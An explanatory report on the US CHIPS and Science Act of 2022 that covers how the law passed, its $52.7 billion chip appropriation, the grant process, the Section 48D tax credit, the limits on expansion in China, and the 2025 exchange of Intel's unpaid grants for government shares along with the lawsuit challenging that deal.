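# The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and semiconductor industrial policy

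## How the law came about and where its money goes

President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act (Public Law 117-167) on August 9, 2022. CHIPS stands for "Creating Helpful Incentives to Produce Semiconductors". One part of the law, the CHIPS Act of 2022, pays companies to make semiconductors, or chips, in the United States. The other part sets policies and spending targets for federal science agencies. Economists often cite the law as a key part of the revival of American industrial policy, meaning government support for a chosen industry.

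### Making a chip

A chip is a small piece of silicon, or occasionally another semiconducting material, that can carry billions of tiny electronic switches called transistors. Logic chips compute, memory chips store data, and analog chips handle things like power and sensor signals. Engineers design the circuits with specialized software and license ready-made blocks for standard functions instead of designing everything from scratch.

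Fabrication takes place in a factory called a fab, on round silicon wafers that each hold hundreds of chips. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material and shine light through a mask, a kind of stencil for the circuit pattern. Etching then removes material along the pattern, other machines add new layers, and the cycle repeats until the circuits are complete. A different plant usually packages the chips. It cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them, and encloses each one in a protective case with electrical connections. Most AI processors need advanced packaging, which joins several chips closely in one unit. A chip can cross national borders up to 70 times along the way, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan research staff of Congress.

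The chip industry calls each generation of manufacturing process a "node" and labels it with a size in nanometers. The number once measured part of the transistor. For advanced chips it is now a marketing term, though a smaller number still generally means a newer process. Leading-edge chips come from the newest processes, while mature-node chips, which cars, weapons and appliances still need, come from older ones.

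Each new node made fabs more expensive, and many American firms gave up manufacturing. They became "fabless", designing chips and paying other companies, called foundries, to make them. The model worked well commercially, and four of the world's ten largest chip vendors in 2022 (Qualcomm, Broadcom, AMD and Apple) were fabless American companies. But the foundries they used were mostly in East Asia.

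### Why Congress worried

The United States had around 37 percent of the world's chip fabrication capacity in 1990 and about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *The CHIPS Act of 2022 Section-by-Section Summary* put the recent share at 12 percent. These figures measure capacity by location, but the US share is larger when measured by ownership. According to Sargent and colleagues, firms headquartered in the United States had 22 percent of world capacity in 2020, more than those of any other country. They attribute the shift in location to foreign subsidies, lower operating costs abroad, the fabless model and the pull of Asia's electronics clusters.

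The gap was widest in the most advanced logic chips. Only Samsung of South Korea and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made them, and neither did so in the United States. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, so a war could cut off supply from Taiwan. The Defense Department was also vulnerable because it had relied for more than a decade on a single foundry in the United States for secure leading-edge chips.

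When the pandemic began, carmakers expected demand to fall and cut their chip orders. Consumer electronics companies, whose sales were rising, took up the spare capacity and paid a premium for it. When carmakers tried to order again, no capacity was left for them, and they and some makers of medical equipment had to cut production. More American fabs might not have prevented this, because a fab in Texas can fill its order book with electronics work as easily as one in Taiwan. Still, the shortage made a slow industrial trend visible to voters and members of Congress.

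### Two bills become one

The law grew out of two bills from 2020. Senators Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Endless Frontier Act on May 21. According to the Association of American Universities' *Summary*, the bill proposed $100 billion over five years for a new technology directorate at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research. The directorate would have worked on ten "key technology areas", and the Commerce Department would have funded regional technology hubs.

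The CHIPS for America Act followed on June 10, introduced by Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat. It focused on factories, with a 40 percent refundable tax credit for investment in fabs and their equipment, which would shrink after 2024 and phase out in 2027, and a $10 billion federal fund to match state and local incentives (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2020). ITPro's *Lawmakers propose $22.8B in semiconductor funding* put the whole package at $22.8 billion. Some later accounts, including *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025), give $52 billion for this bill, but that sum seems to belong to the Senate bill of the following year.

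Congress acted on the factory bill first, putting part of it into the annual defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on January 1, 2021. Section 9902 let the Commerce Department offer grants, loans and loan guarantees for fabs, with a limit of $3 billion per award unless the president certified that a larger one was necessary. Section 9906 called for a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a packaging program and research on measurement. Another section created a research network under the Defense Department. The act is still the legal basis for the chip programs, and much of the 2022 law amends it. But the 2021 act did not include the tax credit or supply any money, and the subsidy program went unfunded for 19 months.

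Schumer combined the funding with the research bill in the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which the Senate passed on June 8, 2021 by 68 votes to 32. Erten and colleagues count 19 Republicans in favor, including their leader, Mitch McConnell. The bill contained $52 billion to carry out the chip programs already in law (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2021). The House passed its own version, the America COMPETES Act, on February 4, 2022, and in May a committee of both chambers began to reconcile the two.

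Those talks stalled in early July. *CHIPS and Science Act heads to Biden's desk* (Ambrose and Thomas, 2022) reports that the Senate then considered a bill for the chip industry alone, while chipmakers warned that without quick action they might invest in countries that already paid subsidies. A group of senators added the science provisions that negotiators had already agreed on. The Senate passed the combined bill on July 27 by 64 to 33, and the House followed the next day by 243 to 187. House Republican leaders had urged their members to vote no, according to the Journal of Accountancy, but 24 Republicans voted yes.

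The proposed research funding shrank considerably before the law passed. Schumer and Young first proposed $100 billion for the technology directorate, which the Senate later cut to $29 billion. The final law recommended that the annual budget of what became the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP) rise to about $4 billion over five years, which Ambrose and Thomas estimate as an extra $16 billion for NSF. Negotiators also dropped a Senate proposal to immediately double the budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The chip funding stayed at almost exactly the level in the earlier House and Senate bills.

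### Money and permission

Federal spending normally takes two steps. An authorization sets up a program and may name a sum for it, but the money comes from a later appropriation. Congress authorized the chip programs in 2021, and the 2022 law appropriated the money, setting the amount for each year through fiscal 2027. The Commerce Department therefore did not need a new vote every year to keep its subsidies going.

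For the science agencies, the law mostly authorized money without appropriating it. It recommends that over five years Congress roughly double the yearly budgets of NSF, to $18.9 billion, and of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to $2.3 billion. It also recommends raising the budget of the Energy Department's Office of Science by nearly half, to $10.8 billion. Congress decides each year whether to meet such targets. It had authorized similar growth in 2007 and 2010, then appropriated much less. Knowing this history, science organizations asked for a guaranteed "down payment" of $10 billion, but Ambrose and Thomas report that they did not get it.

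*Public Law 117–167* (2022) divided the chip appropriation among four funds. The largest pays for both of the Commerce Department programs in this table.

| Agency and purpose | Amount | Fiscal years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce: factories | $39.0 billion | 2022–2026 | Grants, loans and loan guarantees for fabs and their suppliers; $2 billion is only for mature-node chips |
| Commerce: research and development | $11.0 billion | 2022–2026 | The NSTC, advanced packaging, measurement science and up to three manufacturing institutes |
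| Defense | $2.0 billion | 2023–2027 | The Microelectronics Commons, a university-based network for prototypes and training |
| State | $0.5 billion | 2023–2027 | Work with other governments on supply chains and secure telecommunications |
| NSF | $0.2 billion | 2023–2027 | Training and education for chip workers |
| **Total** | **$52.7 billion** | | |

Congress front-loaded the money, assigning $24 billion to fiscal 2022, which ended about seven weeks after Biden signed the law. Of that, $19 billion was for factories, $2.5 billion for packaging research, $2 billion for the NSTC and $500 million for other research. The Commerce Department's factory and research money remains available until spent, but each year's $400 million for the Defense Department expires at the end of that fiscal year.

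The law allows up to $6 billion of the factory money to support as much as $75 billion in loans and loan guarantees. This is possible because budget rules count only a loan's estimated long-term cost to the government, mainly expected defaults and any interest subsidy.

The law provides $1.5 billion on top of the $52.7 billion for the Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund, which supports open designs for mobile networks so that smaller suppliers can compete with the Chinese company Huawei. This money has its own section in the law, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 4346* (2022) lists it separately, for a combined $54.2 billion. The Senate Commerce Committee reached the same total.

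Neither figure includes the tax credit, because it reduces the taxes companies owe (or pays them the difference if the credit is larger) and doesn't draw on these funds. The law set the credit at 25 percent of qualifying investment, and Congress raised it to 35 percent in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office expected the original version to cost $24.3 billion through 2031, but the total is not capped and rises with the amount companies invest.

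News reports in 2022 often used a much bigger number, $280 billion, as in EY's *House clears $280 billion 'Chips-Plus' bill for President's signature, 243-187* (2022). The budget office's figures roughly account for that total. The bill authorized about $200 billion, mostly for research, but Congress had not yet provided that money. The bill would also add $79.3 billion to deficits over ten years through about $55 billion of spending and $24 billion of lost revenue.

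### The arguments in 2022

Supporters wanted a chip supply that a war, a trade dispute or a typhoon in East Asia could not cut off, and weapons that ran on chips made at home. They repeatedly cited China. Sargent and colleagues put the Chinese government's spending on the industry at about $150 billion and describe its aim as global dominance by 2030, although Chinese companies still made mostly generic chips and were at least a generation behind. Representative Michael McCaul, a Republican sponsor of the 2020 factory bill, said it would "ensure the next generation of semiconductors are produced in the US, not China". Chipmakers argued that other governments paid for fabs and that the United States would keep losing them until it did the same. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *CHIPS for America Act Would Strengthen U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing, Innovation* (2020) presented the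 bill as a counter to "competing nations' massive government incentives".

Jobs were the other selling point. The same association forecast 42,000 new jobs in the industry, which pays some of the highest wages in American manufacturing. But chipmaking needs an enormous amount of capital per worker, so lawmakers who mainly wanted to create jobs would probably have picked a different industry. Erten and colleagues think the promise of jobs mattered to the law's political chances, while many policymakers cared more about security and supply.

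These aims do not all require the same factories. The shortage that hurt carmakers was a strong argument for mature-node chips, which the auto industry depends on, while the worry about Taiwan was largely about leading-edge chips. Congress reserved only $2 billion of the $39 billion for mature nodes and left most of the choice to the Commerce Department.

The opponents' best-documented complaint was about cost. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion* called the bill's objectives admirable but objected that Congress had not paid for them while inflation was at a 40-year high. The committee's president, Maya MacGuineas, argued in The Fiscal Times' *Semiconductor Bill Will Add $79 Billion to the Deficit* (2022) that there were "plenty of options to offset the costs". Her criticism of the process had merit, because the law keeps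 its chip spending off the "pay-as-you-go" scorecards, which are meant to make Congress offset new costs.

The inflation argument was weaker. The American Action Forum, a center-right policy group, wrote that the bill would add about $270 billion to the deficit over a decade. That is more than three times the official estimate, and the group seems to have counted the authorized research money as if Congress were certain to provide it. Even so, it called the combined deficit effects of this bill and that summer's climate and energy bill "relatively modest" and warned against overstating the risk to inflation.

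The law's supporters faced a harder question about whether the subsidies would change chipmakers' plans. Chipmakers are large companies with plenty of capital, and a grant for a fab that a company would have built anyway adds no security. By warning about going abroad, chipmakers implied that the money would be decisive, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. In April 2023, Sargent and colleagues still listed among the open questions for Congress whether the government was drawing in private investment or paying for what the industry would have done by itself.

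## How the grants, the tax credit and the limits on China work

Companies had to compete for the $39 billion in funding for factories and then negotiate terms with the CHIPS Program Office, which the Commerce Department set up inside NIST. The tax credit involves much less bargaining, because any company that builds a qualifying plant can claim it. Both the funding and the credit come with limits on what a recipient may build in China.

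### From funding notice to payment

The program office published its first funding notice in February 2023, for chip fabs and packaging plants. It expanded the notice in June to cover large materials and equipment projects, and issued a separate notice for smaller ones in September. Companies first sent in a short statement of interest, then a full application describing their construction plans, customers and financial forecasts. In February 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that leading-edge chipmakers alone had asked for more than $70 billion and that she planned to spend about $28 billion on them.

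Staff gave the most weight to economic and national security. They also considered whether the plant would find buyers and whether the company could pay its share and had permits and workers. Under the notice, applicants could expect a grant of roughly 5 to 15 percent of a project's capital cost. To set the amount, staff looked at each project's expected profits, capital costs and other incentives, including the tax credit, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Staff aimed to pay only what a project needed to go ahead, but the forecasts came from the applicants, who knew far more about their costs than the government did.

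If an application looked "reasonably likely to receive an award", the department and the applicant signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, which stated an amount but was not binding. The department then carried out due diligence on the company's finances, technology and security risks before negotiating a final contract. It signed the first preliminary memorandum in December 2023 and announced the first final award in September 2024, 19 months after the funding notice. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 12 companies that had preliminary terms but no final award.

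Even a final award does not put the whole grant in the company's account. The company spends its own money first, proves that it has reached a milestone, and then receives the payment attached to it. Three kinds of date govern this, and GAO defines them as follows:

| Date | What it applies to | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated completion date | One milestone | It can still collect the payment |
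| Due date | One milestone | It loses the right to that payment |
| Clawback date | The entire project | The government may demand back money it has already paid |

A company that expects to install its first machines by June 2027, under a contract with a due date of December 2028, can run 18 months late and still be paid in full. This slack makes sense for projects that depend on permits, specialized workers and machines from abroad, but it also means that meeting a due date is weak evidence that a fab is on schedule. Of the 24 milestones that companies had been paid for by April 2026, GAO found that all met their due dates and only about half met their anticipated dates. The count excludes Intel's milestones because its 2025 share deal removed those it had yet to reach.

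### Sharing unexpected profits

A company that wants a bigger grant has a reason to understate its project's expected profits. Upside sharing, which the first notice required for grants above $150 million, weakens that incentive. If a project earned much more than the company had forecast, the company would pay the government part of the excess, up to 75 percent of the grant.

In an example with invented numbers, a company privately expects a fab to earn $10 billion, and its contract gives the government half of any profit more than 10 percent above the forecast. If the company forecasts honestly, sharing starts at $11 billion, so it owes nothing when the fab earns $10 billion. If it forecasts only $7 billion, it may get a larger grant, but sharing starts at $7.7 billion and it owes $1.15 billion on the same profit. The company could still gain by lying if the extra grant were larger than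 that, and the cap guarantees that it keeps at least a quarter of its grant however much the fab earns.

GAO counted upside-sharing agreements for 27 of the 40 projects funded by July 2025. Chipmakers disliked upside sharing, partly because it meant disclosing their finances to the government. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in March 2023 that some of the program's conditions were unacceptable.

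### Who received the money

By the end of January 2025 the department had awarded up to $30.7 billion in grants to 19 companies for 40 projects, along with $5.5 billion in loans to two of them. The table gives the main awards as the department announced them, before any later changes.

| Company | Grant, up to | Loans, up to | Main sites | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | | Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio, Oregon | Leading-edge logic, advanced packaging |
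| TSMC | $6.6 billion | $5.0 billion | Arizona | Leading-edge logic |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | | New York, Idaho | Leading-edge memory |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | | Texas | Mostly leading-edge logic |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | | Texas, Utah | Mature-node analog and processing chips |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.5 billion | | New York, Vermont | Current-generation and mature-node chips |
| SK hynix | $0.46 billion | $0.5 billion | Indiana | Advanced packaging of memory for AI |
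| Amkor | $0.41 billion | | Arizona | Advanced packaging |

The first four companies received more than four-fifths of the grant money. The Congressional Research Service estimates that about 59 percent of the funding went to leading-edge logic chips, 20 percent to leading-edge memory and 10 percent to current-generation and mature-node chips. Much of the rest went to packaging and materials. So the department treated dependence on Taiwan as the main problem and the carmakers' chip shortage as a smaller one. Older chips still received roughly $3 billion, more than the $2 billion Congress had reserved for them.

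Intel's figure leaves out Secure Enclave, a separate program to make chips for the military.

### Childcare, wages and communities

Congress wrote some of the social conditions into the law, which requires recipients to pay construction workers the prevailing local wage, invest in training, and widen opportunities for economically disadvantaged people. The Commerce Department added others. The best known required any company asking for more than $150 million to submit a plan for giving its factory and construction workers access to childcare. The department also encouraged agreements with construction unions and favored applicants that promised to limit share buybacks.

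The columnist Ezra Klein made the best-known criticism in the *New York Times* in April 2023, calling the approach "everything-bagel liberalism." He argued that even if each goal is worthy, a program that pursues all of them at once can fail at its main task. Fabs already cost more to build in the United States than in Taiwan, and every extra plan took time to write, review and negotiate.

Raimondo replied that the childcare rule was about finding workers. She said the country had too few construction workers and technicians, few women worked in either job, and many would not take one without childcare. The shortage was real enough that TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 for lack of people with the skills to install its equipment. But a childcare plan could hardly have produced experienced installers within a year. TSMC instead brought some from Taiwan, which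 led to a dispute with local construction unions that lasted until December 2023.

It is hard to find a fab that the childcare rule itself delayed. The Congressional Research Service attributes late projects to uncertainty about federal money, a lack of skilled workers, weak customer demand and environmental planning. Critics can reasonably answer that the money was late partly because the applications were so complicated, and one applicant complained in 2024 that the process had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". The complaint about environmental rules had more success, and in October 2024 Congress exempted certain subsidized projects from federal environmental review. The Trump administration later dropped childcare requirements from some existing awards.

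### The Section 48D credit

The tax credit gets less attention than the grants but can be worth far more to a company. *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, rates the credit as more important than the grants. Companies must compete for grants, as The Tax Adviser's *The CHIPS Act's Semiconductor Production Credit* explains, whereas a company that meets the credit's conditions can claim it without being selected.

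Section 48D of the tax code, *Advanced manufacturing investment credit*, sets the credit at 35 percent of the cost of qualified property that a company puts into service during the year. The property must be part of a plant whose main purpose is to make chips or chipmaking equipment. The credit covers machines and the factory building, but not land or office space. Chip design, research and most production of materials do not qualify, although the Treasury Department decided in 2024 that making wafers does.

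A chipmaker in the middle of an expensive expansion often owes little or no tax, but it can still receive the credit as cash. The law treats the credit as tax the company has already paid, and the Treasury refunds any amount beyond what it owes.

A fab that costs $20 billion, of which $16 billion is qualifying property, would earn a credit of $5.6 billion at the 35 percent rate. A grant for 10 percent of the total cost would provide another $2 billion. The company could receive both, for a total of $7.6 billion, or 38 percent of the cost. The net benefit is somewhat lower, because the company must subtract the credit from the cost it deducts for depreciation. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, this raises its taxes by about $1.2 billion over time.

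At the original 25 percent, the same credit would have been worth $4 billion. The higher rate, from a tax law of July 2025, applies to property that goes into service after December 31, 2025, regardless of when the company decided to build. A company that broke ground on a fab in 2023 therefore gets the higher rate on machines it starts using there in 2026, so part of the increase rewards investments that companies had already chosen to make.

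Congress did not move the credit's deadline, as Leddy notes in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, so construction must still begin by December 31, 2026. Under Treasury rules, a company can meet the deadline by starting significant physical work or by spending 5 percent of the cost, and it then generally has ten years to finish. A fab begun in December 2026 could therefore still earn the credit in 2036.

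### What it costs and whether to extend it

The Congressional Budget Office's 2022 estimate that the tax credit would cost $24.3 billion is now out of date. The Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), which projects the cost of tax bills for Congress, estimated that raising the credit by ten percentage points, to 35 percent, would add $14.9 billion through 2034. That implies the committee expected roughly $149 billion of qualifying property, on which the full 35 percent credit would cost about $52 billion.

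Even this may be low. Companies have announced more than $825 billion of chip investments since the law passed, according to the Korean news report *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (Park, 2026). If half of that qualified at the higher rate, the credit would cost around $144 billion. This is an upper-end guess, because announced plans often shrink or slip.

The chip industry wants Congress to extend the tax credit and expand what it covers. In *Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and 17 other groups asked Congress to include chip design. SEMI (2026), which represents equipment and materials suppliers, also wants materials covered and warned that a lapse would threaten billions of dollars in planned investment. SEMI's members would receive much of the money, but the credit is large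 enough to take the warning seriously. Without it, our example fab would lose $5.6 billion, and South Korea, Taiwan and Japan offer tax breaks of their own.

Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, argued in November that tariffs cannot replace the tax credit. Park reports that Gelsinger thinks tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States, while the credit makes building affordable. Gelsinger wants the credit to run through 2032 because choosing a site, getting permits and building a fab take years.

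In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to open the chip tax credit to builders of AI data centers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025). A Bloomberg Government commentary, *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (2025), objected that taxpayers were already underwriting the AI boom.

Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute on November 12, argued that Congress should let the credit expire on schedule, as the easiest way to stop subsidizing data centers and the AI buildout. The current credit pays for chip factories, so calling it a data center subsidy is a stretch. But those factories increasingly make processors and memory for data centers, and demand for these chips is strong enough that many of the plants might be profitable without help. That argument is much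 weaker for mature-node chips, where Chinese competition holds prices down.

York, an economist at the Tax Foundation, objects more broadly to favoring one industry. She would let every industry deduct the full cost of its investments immediately, which she considers simpler and more efficient. The 2025 tax law has since gone a long way in that direction by allowing immediate deductions for equipment and many new factories. Chipmakers can combine these deductions with the credit, so the credit's defenders need to show that chips deserve more than the generous treatment other manufacturers now get. Their best arguments are national security and foreign subsidies.

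An extension has support in both parties. The Senate Finance Committee's *Crapo, Wyden Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit* records an August 2026 promise by the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat to work for one. On November 19, John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona, whose states host large Samsung and TSMC sites, introduced a bill to extend the credit for five years (S. 5809), which went to the same committee. But Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, reported on November 30 that Congress had less than three weeks of work scheduled and faced a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown. The credit was not among the priority bills it listed. Congress has often revived expired tax breaks retroactively, but a company deciding whether to build a $20 billion fab would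 be taking a risk if it counted on that.

### The limits on China

A grant for a fab in Arizona could free up a company's own money for one in China, and Congress wrote the guardrails to prevent that. For ten years after an award, the recipient may not materially expand chip manufacturing in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

Under the Commerce Department's final rule, from September 2023, an expansion counts if the company adds factory space, such as a new cleanroom or production line, and raises a plant's capacity by more than 5 percent. Replacing old machines with better ones in the existing space does not count.

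The limits are looser for older chips, which the law calls "legacy" chips. For logic, that means the 28-nanometer generation or older. A recipient may expand an existing plant for these chips by up to 10 percent. It may also build a new one if at least 85 percent of the output goes into products used in the host country, so a company can build a plant in China to supply Chinese carmakers but not to flood the world market. The exception does not cover older chips that the department considers critical to national security, such as those built to withstand radiation.

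Another guardrail bars grant recipients from doing joint research with, or licensing technology to, "foreign entities of concern" when the technology raises national security concerns. These entities include companies that the Chinese government controls and those on certain US sanctions and export-control lists. Work on international technical standards is exempt.

A company that breaks either rule may have to repay its entire grant. The tax credit has its own penalty, which the Treasury Department set out in a final rule in October 2024. A company that breaks the limits on expansion must repay the full credit unless it reverses the expansion in time, but the penalty does not apply to research or licensing. For the credit, the ten years start when the property goes into service, so a company that claims it on machines it starts using in 2036 would face limits in China until 2046.

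South Korean companies had the most to lose, because Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an and SK hynix makes much of its working memory in Wuxi. In 2023 their government asked Washington to raise the 5 percent threshold to 10. The Commerce Department refused, but dropped a proposed $100,000 limit on transactions and left the amount to be set in each contract. The freedom to upgrade existing plants was probably worth more to the companies, since newer machines can fit more memory on each wafer. But they need American permission to bring in many of those machines, so export controls may now restrict them more than the grant conditions do. In August 2025 the department moved to withdraw the standing permission that Samsung and SK hynix had for their Chinese fabs, and later approved shipments for 2026 only.

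Some members of Congress think the guardrails are too loose. In late 2025 a bipartisan group proposed to bar grant recipients for ten years from buying Chinese chipmaking equipment for their American plants.

There is little public evidence about enforcement. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that the government had publicly rescinded or reduced, which suggests that no company had lost a grant for breaking the guardrails. Repayments of the tax credit would be harder to spot because tax returns are confidential.

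## Government shareholdings since 2025 and what the subsidies have built

On March 4, 2025, President Trump told Congress that the CHIPS Act was a "horrible, horrible thing" and asked it to scrap the law. He said that companies took the grants without spending them on fabs, and that tariffs would do more to make them build. Congress kept the law and raised its tax credit four months later. The administration began changing the grants on its own.

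### The 4 percent goal

On March 31 Trump created the US Investment Accelerator, an office in the Commerce Department, to take charge of the CHIPS Program Office and negotiate "much better deals" than Biden's. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Almost every existing award exceeded that share, as only two of the 40 projects had grants worth 5 percent of their cost or less.

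A grant's share of the cost falls if the government pays less or if the company promises to build more. By July 2026 the Congressional Research Service had found two companies below 4 percent, TSMC and Micron, both because they had promised to invest more. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona grew from $65 billion to $165 billion, so its $6.6 billion grant fell from about 10 percent of the total to about 4 percent. Micron's grant rose by $275 million. Neither change saved taxpayers money, and TSMC had announced its increase in March, before Lutnick described the goal to senators. Samsung, which has a $4.7 billion grant toward a $37 billion project, would have to promise a total of about $119 billion to reach 4 percent.

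By April 2026 the department had amended its contracts with 14 companies, according to GAO. Many of the changes were minor, such as more flexible spending on training. But the department also dropped upside sharing on two projects. That doesn't look like a better deal unless it got something else in return, as it did from Intel, which gave it shares.

### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel was in a weak position to resist. It had lost about $19 billion in 2024, and its new foundry business had few outside customers. By the end of June 2025, Intel had received only $2.2 billion of its $7.9 billion grant and was waiting for another $850 million it had already earned, even though its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, had called the grant contract "ironclad" in December 2024.

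Intel also had an award from Secure Enclave, a program to give the military and intelligence agencies a protected domestic supply of advanced chips, including for classified work. In 2024, Congress set aside $3.5 billion of the $39 billion factory fund for the program. The Defense Department oversees it, and the terms of Intel's award are secret.

On August 22, 2025, the two sides agreed to exchange the unpaid money from both awards for 9.9 percent of Intel.

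| Source of the money | Amount | What Intel must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the factory grant | $5.7 billion | Nothing; the remaining milestones are gone |
| Secure Enclave | $3.2 billion | Meet the program's original terms |
| **Total, for 433.3 million shares** | **$8.9 billion** | |

The government received its Intel shares for $8.9 billion it had already awarded to the company. If that is counted as new money, the price was $20.47 a share, about 17 percent below the market price of $24.80.

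The government also received a warrant, a right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51 percent before August 25, 2030. The warrant is meant to discourage Intel from selling the fabs, and the penalty for selling grows with the share price. At $60 a share, the government would gain about $9.6 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. In most shareholder votes, the government must vote as Intel's board recommends.

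The drawback for taxpayers was the loss of the milestones. Under the amended contract, Intel's six projects would count as complete once the company had spent $7.865 billion, the full amount of its grant, on eligible costs. The department decided that Intel had already done so and no longer requires reports on the milestones it removed. Intel's subsidized project in Ohio therefore counts as complete, although the company does not expect to open a fab there until 2030.

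### What the stake is worth

The stake's value has swung widely. The table multiplies the full 433.3 million shares by Intel's price on each date.

| Date | Share price | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| August 22, 2025 (deal) | $24.80 | $10.7 billion |
| June 22, 2026 (record close) | $140.94 | $61.1 billion |
| July 15, 2026 | $102.99 | $44.6 billion |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4 billion |
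| December 2, 2026 (early trading) | $59.68 | $25.9 billion |

The administration mainly defends the Intel deal by arguing that taxpayers should get a return on money Biden would have given away. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC on July 2, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." His figure was too high even for the June peak, when the stake was worth about $52 billion more than the $8.9 billion the government paid for it. By early December the gain was about $17 billion.

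The government's gain on its Intel shares is still large. Upside sharing could have recovered at most $5.9 billion, or three-quarters of Intel's grant. But the government has not sold the shares, and part of its gain came from existing shareholders, whose stakes were diluted. The rise in the share price is also weak evidence of whether the subsidy worked. Moadel (2026), in *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*, reports that Intel's data center and AI revenue rose 78 percent in a year, and that its custom chip business now brings in more than $5 billion a year. Bloomberg Government's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026) adds that Apple and Tesla were showing interest in Intel's manufacturing by May. Government backing may have helped Intel attract customers, but that would be an uncomfortable kind of success because the government also regulates them.

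### The lawsuit

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued Lutnick, the Commerce Department and the company's directors in Delaware on March 5, 2026. In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026), he asks the court to cancel the government's shares and warrant. He argues that Congress authorized financial assistance for chip factories, but that no law lets the department take shares in a listed company in return.

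The Justice Department maintains that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). One point in Paisner's favor is that Congress has explicitly granted the power to buy into companies when it wanted to, as in the 2008 bank rescue. In the government's favor, the Commerce Department has always attached financial conditions to its awards, and taking equity is not so different from taking a share of profits. When Intel announced the deal, it warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might undo it.

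Paisner also claims that the directors gave in to threats and got nothing meaningful in return for the stock. On August 7, 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan visited the White House four days later. Trump said afterwards that he had asked for 10 percent of the company and that Tan had agreed to consider it.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) recounts WIRED's report on internal notes and board minutes that became public in November 2026. The documents show that David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce a deal that Friday. Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider the value of having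 the administration on its side, including with customers. According to the minutes, the directors found the proposed terms unattractive. They approved the deal two days later.

Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The notes make it hard to believe that the directors felt free to refuse, but getting the cash without milestones was worth something to Intel. As of June, it had earned only about $850 million of the $5.7 billion it was still owed under the factory grant. The other $4.8 billion or so depended on future milestones, and Intel had just slowed construction in Ohio.

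Paisner's case looks stronger on the $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, because Intel gave up shares for money that it must still earn on the old terms. He also gets some support from Intel's accounts, which assign only $5.81 a share to the 275 million shares it first issued. That is about $1.6 billion for stock with a market value of $6.8 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). Trump's boast that he "paid zero" for the stake helps him politically, but it also helps Paisner's legal case.

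Paisner also objects that the voting agreement protects the directors' own seats and that their law firm, Skadden, had promised $100 million of free legal work to causes the administration backed. The case is now in federal court, where a judge is due to hear it on December 10. If the judge eventually voids the contract, Intel and the department will have to work out whether the old milestones apply again.

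Other critics worry about how government ownership affects a company. *Trump Team's Secret Ultimatum Exposed in Court* (Rosciglione, 2026) reports that Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute called the deal "straight-up coercion" and said it leads companies to base decisions on politics. Senator Todd Young, the Republican who co-wrote the 2020 research bill, has also criticized the deal.

### Shares in magnet and metal companies

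The department has not demanded shares from every recipient. GlobalFoundries said in August 2025 that the government had taken no stake in it, and GAO mentions no shares in connection with new grants to Bosch ($225 million) and Powerex ($3 million), which make or package power chips. But an unnamed earlier recipient agreed to provide a warrant.

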